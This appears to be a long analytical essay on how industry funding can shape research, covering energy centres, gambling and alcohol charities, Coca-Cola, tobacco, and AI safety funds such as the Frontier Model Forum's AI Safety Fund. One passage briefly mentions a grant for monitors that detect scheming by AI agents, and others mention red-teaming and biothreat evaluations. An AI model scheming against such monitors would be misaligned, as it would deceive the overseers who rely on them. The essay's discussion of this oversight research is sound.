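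Two Columbia professors strongly criticise the study in *Comments on Almond et al.* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025). Jason Bordoff belongs to the university's Center on Global Energy Policy, which the study classed as fossil-funded (Douglas Almond also teaches at Columbia). Bordoff and Heal point out that VADER rates the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas, so it gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." When they used ChatGPT to rate attitudes to gas specifically in the Columbia centre's 1,556 sentences about gas, it rated 24 per cent as positive, against VADER's 68 per cent.

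About a third of those 1,556 "sentences" were fragments such as page headers, tables and references. VADER rated almost 80 per cent of these fragments as positive. The second most favourable passage about gas from the Columbia centre was a set of footnotes on Chinese gas imports.

These are serious problems, but they do not fully explain the result. A bad measure applied equally to every centre would tend to obscure a difference between them rather than create one. Bordoff and Heal also ran ChatGPT only on Columbia's sentences, so their test cannot show whether the gap between funded and less-funded centres would disappear with a better tool.

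Bordoff and Heal's objection to the comparison itself is harder to answer. The Columbia centre writes about energy markets and geopolitics, while many of the less-funded centres focus on climate change and sustainability. A report on trade will use words like "growth" and "stability" more than a report on methane leaks will, whatever the writers think of gas. Bordoff and Heal add that the comparison group left out Harvard's Belfer Center, which covers similar subjects to Columbia's. They also note that the less-funded centres sounded more positive about oil than the funded ones did, which would be odd if oil company money were driving the results.

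Selection could therefore account for much of the difference. Oil companies may give to centres that already study gas markets or already favour gas, which would be industrial selection even if the donations didn't change what the centres write. Comparing each centre's reports before and after its first large donation would help, using a tool that identifies what each sentence is about. For now, the study is weak evidence that money changed anyone's views. Its finding on disclosure is more solid because it does not depend on VADER.

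Little other research exists that could settle the matter. According to Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy*, six researchers went through thousands of articles on industry funding and found only a handful about oil and gas companies. They still saw a pattern of industry influence in that handful.

### What a contract can and cannot close

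Company control over publication is the easiest kind to prevent. A contract can let the company remove only its own trade secrets and set a short, fixed deadline, after which the researchers may publish regardless. It can also guarantee that other academics may see and use the data. Washburn's reviewers gave their highest score for these protections, nine out of ten, to the Texas consortium and to Stanford's revised contract, although companies held every vote on both governing bodies. Firms that share a project may be reluctant to bring secrets into it.

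It is harder to protect the choice of researchers from company influence, but a contract can still help a lot. Washburn recommends giving academics about two thirds of the votes, because an equal split still gives the company a veto, and having outside experts with nothing to gain judge the proposals. None of the ten contracts required all of these measures, so they are not evidence of how well the measures would work together.

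A contract has much less effect on what gets studied, because the company usually chooses the subject before negotiations start. BP had chosen biofuels before Berkeley applied. In eight of the ten agreements, the sponsor largely set the overall research agenda.

A contract can delay a company's power to stop funding, as happened at Berkeley, but a company that pays year by year will eventually regain that power. A long notice period would at least let students finish their degrees.

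No contract clause can remove the hope of future money. Washburn doubted that Berkeley's board members would feel free to use their veto against the institute's only sponsor. Geoffrey Supran, a critic of the oil industry, told Inside Climate News in *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* that friendly treatment can also leave people feeling they owe something in return. He said his own early dealings with oil companies had been entirely positive.

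Removing the contract's conditions does not solve this either. In a note published with Bordoff and Heal's working papers, the Columbia centre says that donations to it are general gifts and that it spends them as it sees fit. This is better than giving donors a vote on projects, but a centre that depends on gifts still needs donors to give again, and they can decline without breaking any agreement.

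Even a good contract needs someone willing to enforce it. As far as Washburn knew, no court had tested any of the ten contracts. If a company overstepped, the university would have to take legal action against a sponsor it probably hoped would renew.

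## Charities that live on voluntary industry donations: gambling, alcohol and food

A company can fund research without contracting with researchers by giving money to a charity, which decides what to fund. The charity has its own trustees, and a researcher who wins one of its grants may never deal with the company. Gambling and alcohol firms in Britain have supported charities this way. But the donations are voluntary and the charities have had little other income, so they have depended on the same companies to keep giving.

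The need to have donations renewed can influence a charity even when the donor gives no instructions. Suppose a charity is considering a £200,000 study that might embarrass a company that gives it £1 million a year. If the director thinks there is a one in five chance that the company will stop giving, the expected loss is £200,000 a year, as much as the study costs. The director may well choose a different study and sincerely see this as careful budgeting.

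Something similar can happen even if every charity ignores what its donors want. If companies keep supporting the charities they like and drop the others, the charities that survive will tend to be those whose honest views suit the industry. This is the same industrial selection that can occur among scientists.

Both effects are hard to detect, because although a company's veto may be recorded in a letter, there is no record of a study that nobody proposed. Some of the most useful evidence is in the charities' own accounts, where they have to describe the risks to their income.

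### GambleAware

GambleAware dates from 2002 and was Britain's leading charity for preventing and treating gambling harm until it closed in March 2026. Almost all its donors were gambling businesses, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for the year to March 2025. That year it spent £37.7 million on treatment, £7.4 million on education and only £3.8 million on research.

The charity chose the research subjects, with advice from academics and people who had experienced gambling harm, and then invited researchers to bid. It did not accept unsolicited proposals. Recipients in 2024/25 included the universities of Plymouth, Wolverhampton and Brighton.

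Its formal governance was strong. In 2018 the trustees decided to stop appointing people who worked in the gambling industry, and by 2025 the board included health service managers, a senior government lawyer and a former appeal court judge. The trustees chose their own successors, published their minutes and every donation, and invited the government and the gambling regulator to observe their meetings. They also acknowledged that trust was a problem for a charity with "both fundraising and commissioning functions in a single industry-funded body".

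Critics of its research objected mainly to the choice of subject. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, co-wrote *Fair Game*, a 2014 study that called for a compulsory levy on gambling companies. In Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025), she argued that research on "problem gamblers" and "responsible gambling" had framed the issue in a way that suited the industry. Will Prochaska, who directs the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, said companies had always been comfortable with studies that traced harm to a gambler's existing conditions, social group or brain.

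This framing affects which remedies seem appropriate. If gambling mostly harms a vulnerable minority, the obvious response is to find and treat them. If fast games and constant advertising cause much of the harm, governments might restrict both, which would cost companies a lot more. Even if every study of individual gamblers were sound, the research as a whole could still be biased towards the cheaper remedy.

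GambleAware maintained that its governance gave the industry no input or influence. It also studied more than individuals. In May 2024 it called for new health warnings about gambling, based on a research programme with more than 7,000 participants, and said it wanted to protect children from heavy exposure to gambling marketing. But the government had already consulted on a levy by then, so the charity probably had fewer future donations to lose.

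Cassidy and Prochaska may be right about the pattern, but their comments do not show that donors caused it. Psychologists tend to study individuals whoever is paying. Hardly any gambling researchers in Britain had never taken GambleAware's money, so it was difficult to compare those it funded with those it did not. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, told Times Higher Education that it was hard to think of a gambling researcher without GambleAware funding. He also knew good behavioural psychologists who stayed out of the field to protect their reputations. If the researchers most suspicious of a field's funding avoid the field, those who remain will be more comfortable with that funding, even if the charity chooses fairly among them.

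GambleAware's accounts show that its voluntary donations fell by more than half, from about £51 million in 2023/24 to £24 million the following year. These figures exclude donations that companies made to it as part of settlements with the regulator. The trustees had listed such a fall among their main risks because they feared that companies would cut back before the compulsory levy began. Companies that expected to pay the levy had an ordinary reason to give less, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they were punishing the charity for its research. The regulator let GambleAware use settlement money to keep services running.

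GambleAware had called for a levy since 2017, which suggests it did not simply serve its donors. But it also stood to gain a steadier income if the government gave it some of the proceeds. The government instead chose public bodies to distribute the money, and in July 2025 GambleAware's trustees decided to close the charity.

GambleAware's last chief executive, Anna Hargrave, wrote to MPs the day before the charity closed, warning of delays and fragmentation in the new system and gaps in the rules on gambling advertising (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware, regarding the closure*, 2026). Jordan Lea, founder of the group Deal Me Out, told SBC News (2026) that the closure could cause a "brain drain" across the sector.

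### Drinkaware

Drinkaware is a British alcohol education charity that began with a 2006 agreement between government agencies and the Portman Group, an industry body. *Be aware of Drinkaware* (McCambridge, Kypri and colleagues, 2013) argues that the Portman Group devised the charity to serve the industry's interests. Drinkaware spends most of its money on public information, such as its website and an online drinking quiz, rather than on research like the alcohol trial that companies helped to fund through the US National Institutes of Health. It is relevant here because a health charity has to report science that its donors may dislike.

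Drinkaware had an income of £6.17 million in 2025, and 92 per cent of it came from voluntary donations by drinks producers, retailers and hospitality businesses, according to its *Annual Trustees’ Report 2025*. Donors could not earmark any of this money. Sim, Chick and colleagues (2020), who receive annual fees as medical advisers to Drinkaware, say in *Comment on Dark Nudges and Sludge in Big Alcohol* that the lack of earmarking means donors have no influence over how the charity uses the money. They add that the largest share comes from supermarkets, which most people would not think of as the alcohol industry.

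A ban on earmarking prevents a brewer from paying for one leaflet and not another, but the brewer can still stop donating. Drinkaware's own list of risks warns that income may fall further if the industry "has concerns about how donations are being spent". Trustees have a duty to consider such risks, and the warning doesn't show that they ever softened anything. But it does show that they know their spending decisions can affect their income, which is enough for the prospect of renewal to influence them.

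In 2023 the charity sensibly moved donors to rolling commitments, so that they would not all decide whether to renew at the same time. It has 124 funders and enough free reserves for about seven months, so it could survive losing several donors, though probably not most of them at once. So far that has not happened. It received between £5.1 million and £6.0 million a year in donations from 2020 to 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE DRINKAWARE TRUST*, and £5.7 million in 2025.

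Drinkaware's board is more open to industry than GambleAware's was in its last years. It can have up to twelve trustees, and no more than two of them may work in the alcohol industry or have a policy role concerning alcohol. The rule is strange because it treats a public health official much like a brewery executive and could exclude people who would challenge the industry. A panel of independent experts advises the board and observes its meetings.

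### How industry bodies described cancer risk

Alcohol raises the risk of several cancers, including breast and bowel cancer, two of the most common. Even low levels of drinking slightly raise the risk of breast cancer. Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues (2018), in *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer*, examined how industry organisations explained these risks to the public.

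In late 2016 they collected everything about cancer from the websites and documents of 27 organisations, one of which they could not access. Two researchers extracted the text and sorted it into 15 categories, and a third settled disagreements. They concluded that the material from 24 of the remaining 26 organisations contained significant omissions or misrepresentations.

The most common failing was to discuss other health risks but omit cancer, or particular cancers. Five organisations denied a link that the evidence supports. Éduc'alcool, a Quebec body, acknowledged that some studies linked alcohol to breast cancer but said nobody had shown that moderate drinking causes it. Others implied that only heavy drinkers were at risk, or listed so many other risk factors that readers might overlook alcohol. Altogether, 21 organisations gave no information or misleading information on breast cancer,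 and 22 did so on bowel cancer.

The figure of 24 out of 26 is weaker evidence about charities than it may seem, because many of the organisations were drinks companies, such as Heineken, Diageo and Carlsberg, writing on their own websites. The two that avoided criticism, in South Africa and Ireland, were also industry bodies, so industry backing did not always go with poor information.

The method also had weaknesses. When the two researchers classified the quotations independently, their agreement scored 0.4 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is fairly low, although researchers can disagree about how a passage misleads while agreeing that it does. Petticrew and colleagues also had no comparison group of public health bodies or independent charities, which may omit information too. Sim and colleagues made this criticism of a later paper from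 the same research group, and it applies equally here.

After a study criticised Drinkaware for three tactics, its advisers and head of research replied in Larsen, Wallace and colleagues' *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website* (2018). They objected to the study's use of a passage that listed age, family history and other causes of breast cancer. Earlier on the same page, Drinkaware had said there was good evidence that alcohol increases the risk, and had put the increase at 7 to 12 per cent for every 10 grams of alcohol a day. Larsen and colleagues defended the list as part of a complete picture and denied that the industry had influenced the page, which a panel of medical experts had approved.

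Their complaint about context is fair, since nobody who read the whole page would have thought alcohol was harmless. But Larsen and colleagues did not address another Drinkaware statement in the study's supplementary examples, that light to moderate drinking was associated with "minimally increased risk of overall cancer".

Petticrew and colleagues replied to the industry bodies in *The strategies of alcohol industry SAPROs* (2018). (SAPROs are "social aspects and public relations organisations".) They said they had never claimed that all the information was wrong, but argued that a mixture of accurate and misleading statements could still leave readers in doubt. They also questioned why a page about alcohol should dwell on risks that readers cannot change. According to SBS's *Industry distorts alcohol cancer risk*, the International Alliance for Responsible Drinking, which represents large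 producers, rejected the study's conclusions and stood by its information.

Public Health England, then a government health agency, was also uneasy about Drinkaware's wording. Before the two organisations launched a joint campaign, its head pressed the charity to say that alcohol causes cancer. "We believe the evidence says cause," he wrote, in an email that appears in *The Perils of Partnership*. They later agreed to commission a joint review of the website. The email makes it harder to dismiss the concern as coming only from a few hostile academics. It doesn't show that a donor had asked for weaker wording, and a cautious medical panel could have produced the same page.

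### Coca-Cola and the Global Energy Balance Network

In food, the published emails show much more about what a donor wanted. Coca-Cola spent $1.5 million to create the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who presented obesity as an imbalance between calories consumed and calories burned. Weight depends on this balance, but this framing drew attention to exercise and away from what people ate and drank.

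The *New York Times* revealed the funding in 2015. The campaign group US Right to Know then obtained Coca-Cola's proposal for the network through a freedom of information request. Rhona Applebaum, the company's chief health and science officer, had emailed the proposal to a few academics in July 2014. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) analyses the proposal and related emails.

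The proposal described a "growing war between the public health community and private industry" and treated energy-balance science as a weapon in it. The network would be an "honest broker" that people could trust for a balanced view. It would also run a multi-year campaign, meet policymakers, train journalists and try to get its scientists onto government panels. It aimed to promote practices that worked "in terms of both policy and profit".

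In March 2014 Applebaum told two of the academics that Coca-Cola needed to be "hands-off" as the network got going. Barlow and colleagues regard this as an attempt to hide the company's role. She may also have wanted the scientists to run it themselves. But the proposal she sent four months later already set out the network's argument, that energy balance was "the only framework that makes sense in addressing obesity". Coca-Cola could then safely leave the scientists alone, because it had chosen both them and the message. Separate trustees who joined after those decisions would have offered little protection.

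One of the academics was Steven Blair, a former president of the American College of Sports Medicine. *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?* reports that no one had published more Coca-Cola-funded papers, and that he had received about $5.4 million for research on energy balance. This looks much like industrial selection. The emails are good evidence of what Coca-Cola intended, but they don't show that Blair or his colleagues changed any findings to please it. One of Barlow's co-authors works for US Right to Know, though anyone can check the company's words.

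Coca-Cola supported scientific meetings through another separate organisation, the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, which gave $100,000 as the main sponsor of a 2012 international congress on physical activity. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* explains that Coca-Cola had set up the institute and that Applebaum ran it while working for the company. In a memo to researchers it sponsored, Coca-Cola said it had no part in choosing topics or speakers. *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* found from emails that Applebaum had helped choose topics for those researchers. In one message she told scientists that Coca-Cola had no part in designing two panels "other than suggesting a topic area". Suggesting a topic is a way of controlling the agenda, though she evidently thought it a minor exception.

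The 2014 proposal also named organisations that Coca-Cola hoped would help spread the network's message, including the International Life Sciences Institute, a scientific non-profit funded by food companies. Coca-Cola expected such partners to be "sympathetic and supportive", but this does not show what the institute did.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

In May 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit best known for rating children's films and games, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute tests AI products that children use, publishes the results for parents and develops safety standards for companies. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that it started with a budget of $20 million a year.

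Its industry-related funders are Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. Other donors include the Walton Family Foundation, the Bezos Family Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and several wealthy financiers. The institute's list of funders gives no amounts, so AI companies could provide a small part of the budget or most of it. The share determines how much renewal matters. Drinkaware could not replace 92 per cent of its income, but a charity that gets 10 per cent from the companies it tests could manage without their money.

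Common Sense Media acknowledges that some funders make products the institute tests. It says the institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and has complete editorial independence over what it publishes. Common Sense told Duffy that funders have no say in the institute's operation. The institute has an advisory board that includes a Stanford computer scientist, a paediatrician and Apple's former head of AI strategy.

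If the institute keeps these promises, they protect the design of its tests and the publication of results, but it will still need future donations. It also operates under Common Sense Media, rather than as a separate charity whose board has no other dealings with its donors. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children's AI safety. They may have agreed on a good law, but a dispute over a product rating could now affect a political alliance as well as a donation.

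Common Sense Media has rated two donors' products as risky, calling OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. It also rated a Google product for schools "high risk" and xAI's Grok "unacceptable risk". Neither Google nor xAI is on the list of funders, but four ratings of very different products are not good evidence of favouritism. The poor rating for ChatGPT-5 is modest evidence of independence, and would be stronger if it came after the OpenAI Foundation's gift.

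Outsiders can check this institute more easily than they could check GambleAware. If it gave a donor's chatbot a suspiciously good rating, another group could run similar tests on the public version. Outsiders would find it harder to notice if the institute avoided a whole subject, such as whether companies design chatbots to keep children talking. The institute could help them judge this by publishing why it chose each topic, and the size and length of every gift. Multi-year gifts that donors couldn't withdraw early would also give it time to publish unwelcome results before it had to ask for more money.

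## Pooled funds with an outside administrator

Pooled funds usually have an outside administrator, who holds the donors' combined money and runs the selection of researchers. The main argument for pooling is that the staff do not depend on any single donor enough to obey it. Drinkaware, which has 124 funders and bans earmarking, already works partly on this principle.

If five companies give equal amounts and one leaves, the fund loses 20 per cent of its income, which is painful but survivable. The charity director was weighing a £200,000 study against a one in five chance of losing a £1 million donor, an expected loss of £200,000. If five companies share that £1 million equally and the study embarrasses only one of them, the expected loss drops to £40,000, and the director will probably go ahead. The other four companies may even welcome the result, since they compete with the fifth.

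Now suppose the study would embarrass all five, perhaps by showing that a safeguard they all advertise doesn't work. If each company decides separately, with a one in five chance of leaving, the expected loss is £200,000 again, but the chance that all five leave is only about one in 3,000. If they confer and act together, the expected loss is the same, but the fund has a one in five chance of losing everything, which few directors could treat as an ordinary budgeting risk.

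Pooling protects research on one company much more than research on a whole industry. It also offers less protection when contributions are unequal, because a company that provides 60 per cent of the money has almost as much influence as a sole donor. Donors from outside the industry help if they give enough to keep the fund running by themselves. But a pool also gives competing companies a regular occasion to discuss which research they would all prefer not to have done.

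### The Council for Tobacco Research

American tobacco companies ran a pooled research fund for more than forty years. The heads of the largest companies set it up in 1954 with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. The fund, which C. C. Little led, was called the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and later the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, and that they could use it to create doubt.

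The council's formal safeguards were respectable. A scientific advisory board chose who received grants, and the council promised those scientists "complete scientific freedom" in their research. The entry *Council for Tobacco Research* on SourceWatch, a wiki very critical of the industry, calls this partly true but misleading. The council had no need to interfere if it picked scientists who were friendly to the industry and had come to rely on the council's grants. That would be industrial selection, reinforced by the hope of further grants.

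SourceWatch's account of the motives deserves some caution, but the council's early appointment of Robert Hockett as associate scientific director fits it. Hockett had been the first scientific director of a foundation that the sugar industry created to fund research supporting its position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

Lawyers handled a second stream of the council's money, which was for "special projects". In its racketeering case against the companies, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) argued that lawyers recommended projects and the companies approved them. The industry's Committee of Counsel received reports on the projects. Its members were the companies' chief lawyers and senior lawyers from three outside firms, according to SourceWatch's *Tobacco Institute Committee of Counsel*.

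Judge Kessler (2006) largely agreed with the government in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* She treated the special projects as part of a joint research effort that the companies' executives and lawyers directed. She ruled that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government had alleged.

Lawyers may also have made the special projects harder for outsiders to examine, because courts generally protect confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (1997) let the council and four cigarette makers join a lawsuit solely to argue over 123 documents about special projects. Someone who looked only at the advisory board and its grants would have seen a fairly normal research charity. A firewall around one grant programme does not stop a funder from running a second programme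 outside it.

The industry had another joint research body, the Center for Indoor Air Research. *A Complex Achievement* (2020) describes both organisations as central to the fraud. In 1998 the companies settled lawsuits by most American states, and the *Master Settlement Agreement* required both organisations to dissolve, the council under a plan it had agreed with New York's attorney general and the centre within 45 days after final approval of the settlement.

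The companies may never re-create the council "or its function in any form". They may form other trade associations, but under rules that suggest what the states thought had gone wrong:

- The association's officers must be its own employees and cannot work for a member company.
- Its lawyers cannot also represent a member.
- It must keep minutes of its board meetings for at least five years.
- For seven years after it forms, state competition authorities can inspect its records if they have reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

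The settlement also bans agreements between manufacturers to suppress research into smoking and health, or to limit competition in providing information about the hazards. The five-donor example carries the same danger. The tobacco companies competed for smokers, but none stood to gain if the council proved that cigarettes caused cancer, so having several donors did little to protect the research.

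### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers had formed in July 2023, launched the AI Safety Fund on 25 October 2023 with initial commitments of more than $10 million (Reuters, 2023). The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

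According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the companies handed administration of the fund to the Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy. An advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience would support it. The companies therefore had a say from the start, but only as advisers.

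Meridian's first grants, in April 2024, went to researchers the fund solicited, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Later that year it held open competitions. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for cybersecurity projects, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for work lasting up to a year. It stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not disqualify a proposal. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign the standard grant agreement.

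Both rounds were open only to research on deployed models. This was practical, because outsiders can rarely study anything else, but it excluded models that companies had not yet released or were keeping for internal use. Some of the most awkward safety questions concern those models. The restriction dates from Meridian's time, before the change of management.

On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing, though the Forum dates the announcement to June. It blamed a decline in upcoming work and the poor funding environment for American non-profits, and nothing suggests that the AI companies played any part in the closure. The fund went to the Forum rather than to an independent administrator. A pooled fund needs an independent successor chosen in advance, because an administrator that is independent of the donors can still run out of money for unrelated reasons.

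An older version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". According to the current version, the Forum has managed the fund directly since Meridian's announcement. Members' fees pay for the Forum and their representatives oversee it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them work in policy or public affairs. Amazon and Meta are not listed among the fund's supporters, but they now help oversee the organisation that runs it.

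| Control point | Under Meridian | Under the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Open calls listed topics but welcomed others in the same field; deployed models only | The remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks |
| The researcher | Meridian ran the selection, with an advisory committee that included company experts | The Forum awards the grants; its current page mentions no advisory committee |
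| Design and data | Applicants proposed their own methods, and evaluators assessed them | No announced change |
| Publication | Open by default, with limits where release could cause harm | No announced change |
| Stopping the money | An outside body managed the money | The companies' own body manages it |
| Future money | Researchers looked to Meridian for the next grant | Researchers look to the companies' own body |

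The largest change is who chooses the researchers. Under Meridian, a company that disliked an applicant would have had to persuade an outside organisation. Now it would deal with the Forum's staff, whose board includes one of the company's employees. The Forum may well keep companies out of individual decisions, but its current page on the fund doesn't describe a rule that does this.

### Grants since the change

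The Frontier Model Forum's record so far does not suggest that it favours tame research. Its first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and its second, awarded in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says it selected the 11 from more than 100 proposals. The second-round recipients include Apollo Research, for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and Morgan State University, for a comparison of how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI.

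This is weak evidence about the Forum's own judgement, though. The deadline for cybersecurity proposals was in January 2025, months before Meridian announced its closure, and the Forum's announcement does not make clear who reviewed them. Meridian may have done much of the reviewing. The announcement also leaves out the size of each grant. The Forum's annual report does not break down how much each donor contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fund could survive if the four companies left together.

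Judging by their titles, all 11 projects concern what models can do, how people might misuse them, or how to test and oversee them. None appears to examine how a developer decides that a model is safe enough to release. This gap is fairly natural because the calls asked for technical research, but it would also appear if the donors controlled the agenda.

Some of the finished work could still displease every donor. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* described a test of 322 questions, built by the non-profit SecureBio, that measures whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. A high score would count against releasing a model without strong safeguards. SecureBio later won a second-round grant, as did Nemesys Insights, which had built a similar test for bacterial threats. Good researchers often win repeat grants, but these two now know that their next application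 may go to the companies' own organisation.

Publication is harder to judge because some results could help an attacker. The bacterial test was awaiting a review of such hazards when the Forum described it. The Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio were also jointly funding a separate laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out biological procedures. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would decide whether and when to release the results. That keeps the decision away from the companies, as long as they do not choose the board.

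The Forum also funds some research outside the AI Safety Fund, including the laboratory study. The tobacco council's special projects are a reason to watch such funding, but the Forum announced its study publicly, named its partner and explained the review. As a simple safeguard, the Forum could publish who approved each project, whichever budget paid for it.

The change matters little for now because little of the money is left. The Forum puts the whole fund at $12 million in its annual report, so less than $3 million remains after two rounds, before subtracting running costs. The change would matter much more if the companies refilled the fund or used it as the model for a larger one.

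### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, Tech Policy Press, 2025) proposes a larger scheme, a fund that would pay for outside assessments of particular companies' models. These assessments are closer to audits than to open-ended research. The fund, rather than the company being assessed, would select and pay the assessors.

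The leading AI companies would provide most of the money, and philanthropists could add to it. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow with the industry. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company. They seem to base the estimate on each company's total capital spending, which ranges from $19 billion to $100 billion. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, so contributions at those levels of spending might be lower. Even so, five companies giving $10 million each would provide four times the AI Safety Fund's total.

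To qualify, assessors would need strong security and a record of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. They would work from a list of approved methods that could change with the technology. Industry, academia and non-profits would help write these requirements. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period, and they could report interference through a protected channel. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

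An independent non-profit would administer the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, although Meridian had announced its closure by the time they wrote. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the new fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. The Forum is the companies' own trade body, so unless the companies handed the money to somebody else, it would be choosing who assessed them.

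Koivula and Tlaie also propose the outside administrator as an answer to competition law, which restricts agreements between rival companies. If competitors met to decide who could assess their products, they might use the meetings to exclude a tough assessor or exchange commercial information. An administrator could collect the money and make the decisions without bringing them together. But Koivula and Tlaie say only that this structure "helps address" the concern. The companies would still have to agree on a contribution rate, and the administrator would need figures on their AI spending that they might not want rivals to see.

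Koivula and Tlaie draw on the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. They shared a strong interest in accurate inspections, because a bad boiler could destroy its owner's business. AI developers have less reason to want accuracy when much of the harm from a bad model would fall on other people. Koivula and Tlaie recognise this, and want liability laws that would make developers pay for more of the damage.

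Pooling suits assessments better than it suits most research, because an assessment usually examines one company's model and the other donors have no obvious reason to protect that company. The list of approved methods is more vulnerable to donor influence, because the proposal gives industry a part in writing it, and all the donors would have the same reason to object to an expensive test that might delay everyone's releases.

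## Government science agencies as intermediaries

The AI Safety Fund lost its independent administrator because a consultancy ran short of work. A government science agency is much less likely to close, and taxpayers pay its staff whether or not a donor is happy. It also has a working system for choosing research. The US National Science Foundation, or NSF (2019), reported receiving about 55,000 proposals a year and funding about 11,000 of them. Three to ten outside experts usually reviewed each proposal.

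In the simplest version of this design, a company and an agency agree on a research subject and a sum. The company pays the agency, or a charity attached to it. The agency invites proposals, asks outside scientists to score them, and picks the winners. The researchers have no contract with the company, so it can neither choose them nor delay their papers.

As with a direct contract, the company has a say over the topic. The officials who decide whether to accept the gift may also want it badly, because if the donor walks away, they may lose a study that the agency could not otherwise afford. This temptation is absent when the law makes companies pay, as with the British gambling levy money that UK Research and Innovation spends.

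The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has twice run into serious trouble with this design.

### The National Football League and brain injury

In 2012 the National Football League (NFL) donated $30 million to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research on subjects including brain injuries. The league called the gift "unrestricted", and its commissioner, Roger Goodell, insisted that NIH would decide how to spend it, according to 6abc's *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study*. The research agreement barred the league from weighing in on the choice of grants. The Foundation for NIH, a separate charity that takes private donations on NIH's behalf, was supposed to act as the intermediary between the league and NIH.

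The National Football League's funding agreement with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had very strong protections against donor influence. The first $12 million went in 2013 to two groups studying chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. For another study that the league had agreed to fund, NIH chose a scientist who had criticised the league, and the league objected.

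Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded in *Democratic Committee Investigation Finds NFL Improperly Attempted to Influence NIH* (2016) that the NFL had improperly tried to influence the selection. They found that NIH had protected the integrity of its review but that the foundation had failed as an intermediary. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the league had used its gift "as leverage to steer funding away from one of its critics". The league's own website carried his statement in *House report*, along with the league's rejection of the allegations.

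Democrats conducted the investigation alone. Republicans asked for a review of its claims, saying the controversy had damaged the reputations of leading brain trauma experts, but the Democrats stood by their findings.

If their account is right, the league crossed the firewall after the reviewers had finished, and it could do so because it had not yet handed over all the money. A donor who makes an "unrestricted" gift does not limit how the recipient spends it, but can still hold some of it back. After the 2013 grants, $18 million of the gift remained to be allocated, and in 2016 Pallone was still urging the league to honour its commitments. If NIH had held the full $30 million from the start, the league could have complained but would have had much less leverage. NIH is also large enough to ignore a donor's complaint, whereas a small charity might not survive one.

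### The trial of moderate drinking

The second case began with a good scientific question: whether light drinking protects the heart. Older studies suggested that light drinkers have healthier hearts than people who don't drink. But some of those studies counted former drinkers as abstainers, and people often give up drinking because they are ill, which makes abstainers look less healthy. Studies that correct for this find less benefit or none. A trial that assigned people at random to drink or abstain could help settle the question.

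The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial was meant to compare one drink a day with none in nearly 8,000 people around the world, at a cost of about $100 million. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, the part of NIH that funds alcohol research, had a budget of roughly $500 million a year and didn't think it could afford the trial, as Asterisk's *My Primal Scream of Rage* explains. Donors including Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard pledged a total of $67.7 million. The institute was to add $20 million, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following 'significant process irregularities'* (2018).

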